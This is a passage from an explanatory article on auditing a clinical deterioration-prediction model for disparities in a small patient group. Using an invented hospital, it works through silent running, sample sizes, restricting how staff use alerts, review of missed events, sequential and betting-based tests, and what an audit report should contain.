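In a hypothetical case, clinicians see a 75% chance that the model is better for the small group, with a gain equivalent to flagging five more events a year after allowing for false alarms, and a 25% chance that it is worse, with a loss equivalent to three events a year. Deploying it now has an expected gain of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = 3 events a year. A hospital that knew the truth would deploy the model only if it was better, for an expected gain of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 events a year. Perfect information would therefore add 0.75 events a year. Waiting five years for it would forgo an expected 15 events, which would take another 20 years to make up at 0.75 events a year.

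The researchers applied their approach to a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients and needed considerably fewer patients than they would have for precise estimates of calibration. They note that an auditor can make the same calculations within minority subgroups. But the result depends on probabilities that, for a small group, come largely from judgement. Expected benefit also does not account for how the benefit is shared, so someone who thinks a large disparity is wrong even when everyone gains will not accept it as the only test.

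Moons and colleagues believe that the ultimate assessment of fairness takes place when a model is in daily use. But alerts can then prevent the events that an audit counts. One solution is to introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order, so that the wards still waiting provide outcomes the alerts have not affected. With 20 events a year, though, those wards would have very few events to audit.

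### Running the model silently

The hospital can also run the model without showing its predictions to staff, as the researchers did in the P-WIN trial. This is the cleanest way to measure sensitivity, and it suits a model whose benefit is doubtful or a hospital where events build up quickly.

A small group can take years to accumulate enough events for an audit. If a model's sensitivity is 80% in both groups, a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin needs about 99 events in the small group, as calculated earlier. At 20 events a year, that takes about five years. This assumes the large group has unlimited events, and if it has 200 a year, the small group needs slightly more.

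| Margin | Events needed in the small group | Years of silent running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 436 | 22 |
| 10 points | 109 | 5.4 |
| 15 points | 49 | 2.4 |
| 20 points | 28 | 1.4 |

The hospital should plan to stop the silent run after a set number of events, not on a set date. Twenty events a year is an average, so a run of exactly five years would have only slightly better than even odds of reaching 99. A 90% chance would require about 5.6 years. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this kind of probability "assurance" and recommend considering it when planning a study, because a sample that is large enough on average can easily turn out too small.

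During a five-year silent run, the model would identify about 65 events in the small group at its measured sensitivity, but staff would see none of the alerts. Treatments, laboratory tests and record systems would also change in that time, and the vendor would probably replace the model, so the hospital could get a precise answer about a version that nobody uses.

The hospital can shorten the wait by first running the current model on past records. If it still has the inputs from four earlier years and the developers did not train on them, this would add about 80 events immediately. Five similar hospitals could together collect 100 events in a year, provided the model has much the same disparity in all of them. Widening the margin also shortens the wait, but it means accepting a larger disparity.

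### Restricting its use

A restriction limits the damage the model could do while the evidence is poor. Turning the model off for the small group is usually the worst restriction. It uses race to decide who gets a service, which may be illegal. It also denies the group any benefit from the model and prevents the hospital from learning how alerts affect the group's care. If hospitals did this routinely, the groups with the least data would wait longest for every new tool.

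Restricting how staff use the alerts is more promising. Low sensitivity does the most harm when staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and, for instance, check unflagged patients less often. If the hospital uses the model only to add checks, and nurses and families can still call for help as before, a patient the model misses gets the same care as without it. But the hospital then can't use the model to save staff time, which may have been the reason for buying it. Staff may also gradually come to rely on the alerts despite the policy.

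The hospital can also restrict the model to certain wards or age groups if it fails mostly in the others. But individual wards will often have even fewer events in the small group, so the restriction needs a clinical reason as well as a difference in the counts.

### Checking inputs, labels and workflow

Seven missed events are too few for a precise estimate, but clinicians can read all seven records and check each for a misleading oximeter reading, a late blood test, a wrong diagnosis code, or a predicted risk just below the threshold. They should also read a similar number of missed events from the large group, without knowing any patient's race, because they will find something wrong in almost any record if they look hard enough.

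Some of the other evidence covers many more patients. The hospital can compare how often each group has missing inputs, how often doctors order the tests that define the outcome, and how quickly staff respond to alerts. If 30% of patients in the small group lack a recent blood test, compared with 10% in the large group, a few hundred patients in each group are enough to establish the difference.

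This review is most valuable when it finds a cause the hospital can fix. Replacing an unreliable oximeter is worthwhile whether or not the 15-point disparity is real. But finding nothing wrong does not rule out a large disparity, since the model may fail for a reason nobody thought to check. The hospital should do this review whichever other option it chooses, but should not present it as a substitute for the missing events.

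For the invented hospital, I expect the best combination is to use the new model only to prompt extra checks, review the missed events, and monitor the model with a rule for withdrawing it. This assumes the existing tool is poor. If the existing tool flagged 70% of the small group's events, the new model might well be worse for that group, and running the new model silently would be safer.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

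A hospital that monitors a model will want to check the results before all the planned events have occurred. An ordinary 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the hospital looks at the data once. Each further look can produce another significant result by chance, so a hospital that acts on the first one will raise false alarms far more often than intended. The table assumes no real disparity and an equal amount of new data before each look.

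| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With unlimited looks at the data, a significant result is eventually certain. Repeating a non-inferiority test likewise makes a false pass more likely. If the true disparity equals the margin, a model has a 5% chance of passing a single test but about a 13% chance of passing at least one of five annual tests. Adding new events to the 20 that the hospital has already examined and testing again also counts as a second look.

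Sequential methods keep the overall error rate at the intended level. If the hospital fixes the number of looks in advance, it can require stronger evidence at the early ones. In a common scheme with five looks, the P value must be below 0.000005 at the first look, 0.0013 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. The final test is then almost as powerful as a single test.

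Testing by betting allows the hospital to look after every event. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the model is unacceptable. Suppose the large group's sensitivity is known to be 80% and the margin is 10 points, so a sensitivity of 70% or less in the small group is unacceptable. The auditor could use these rules:

- When the model flags an event in the small group, multiply the stake by 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14.
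- When it misses one, multiply the stake by 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

If the true sensitivity is exactly 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.14 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it is lower, the auditor loses on average. In either case, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check the stake as often as they like and pass the model once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model.

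If the invented hospital had started betting before its first year, that year's 13 flagged and 7 missed events would have reduced the stake to 0.33. Even 20 flagged events out of 20 would have raised it only to 14. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% has about a 54% chance of passing by the 99th event, compared with 80% for a single test planned for that point. Raising the chance of passing to 80% with this bet would take about 170 events, or eight and a half years.

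To detect a serious failure, the auditor can run a second bet that multiplies the stake by 5/3 for each missed event and by 5/7 for each flagged one. The hospital withdraws the model if the stake reaches 20. If the true sensitivity is 50%, the stake takes just under two years on average to get there. If it is 65%, the stake will probably never reach 20. Monitoring can therefore protect a small group from a very bad model reasonably quickly, but it can't reliably find a moderate disparity.

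Both bets assume that events are independent, so several events in one patient need to be handled separately. The auditor must also choose the multipliers before seeing the events.

### What an audit report should contain

A report should let readers reach their own conclusion about the disparity and check whether the hospital acted on it. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the model's version and alert threshold, the dates covered, and the number of patients without a score
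- the source of the race data, and the number of events in patients of unknown race
- the events flagged and missed in each group, and how many patients they came from (13 and 7 in the invented hospital's small group)
- each group's false positive rate and calibration
- the disparity with its interval, and the largest disparity not excluded (15 points and 37 points)
- the margin, who chose it, and whether they did so before seeing the results
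- the number of groups, measures and looks at the data
- any differences between groups in how staff tested for or recorded the outcome
- raw estimates beside any that borrow information or infer race, with the assumptions behind them
- a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, the action that follows, and the number of events that will trigger the next decision
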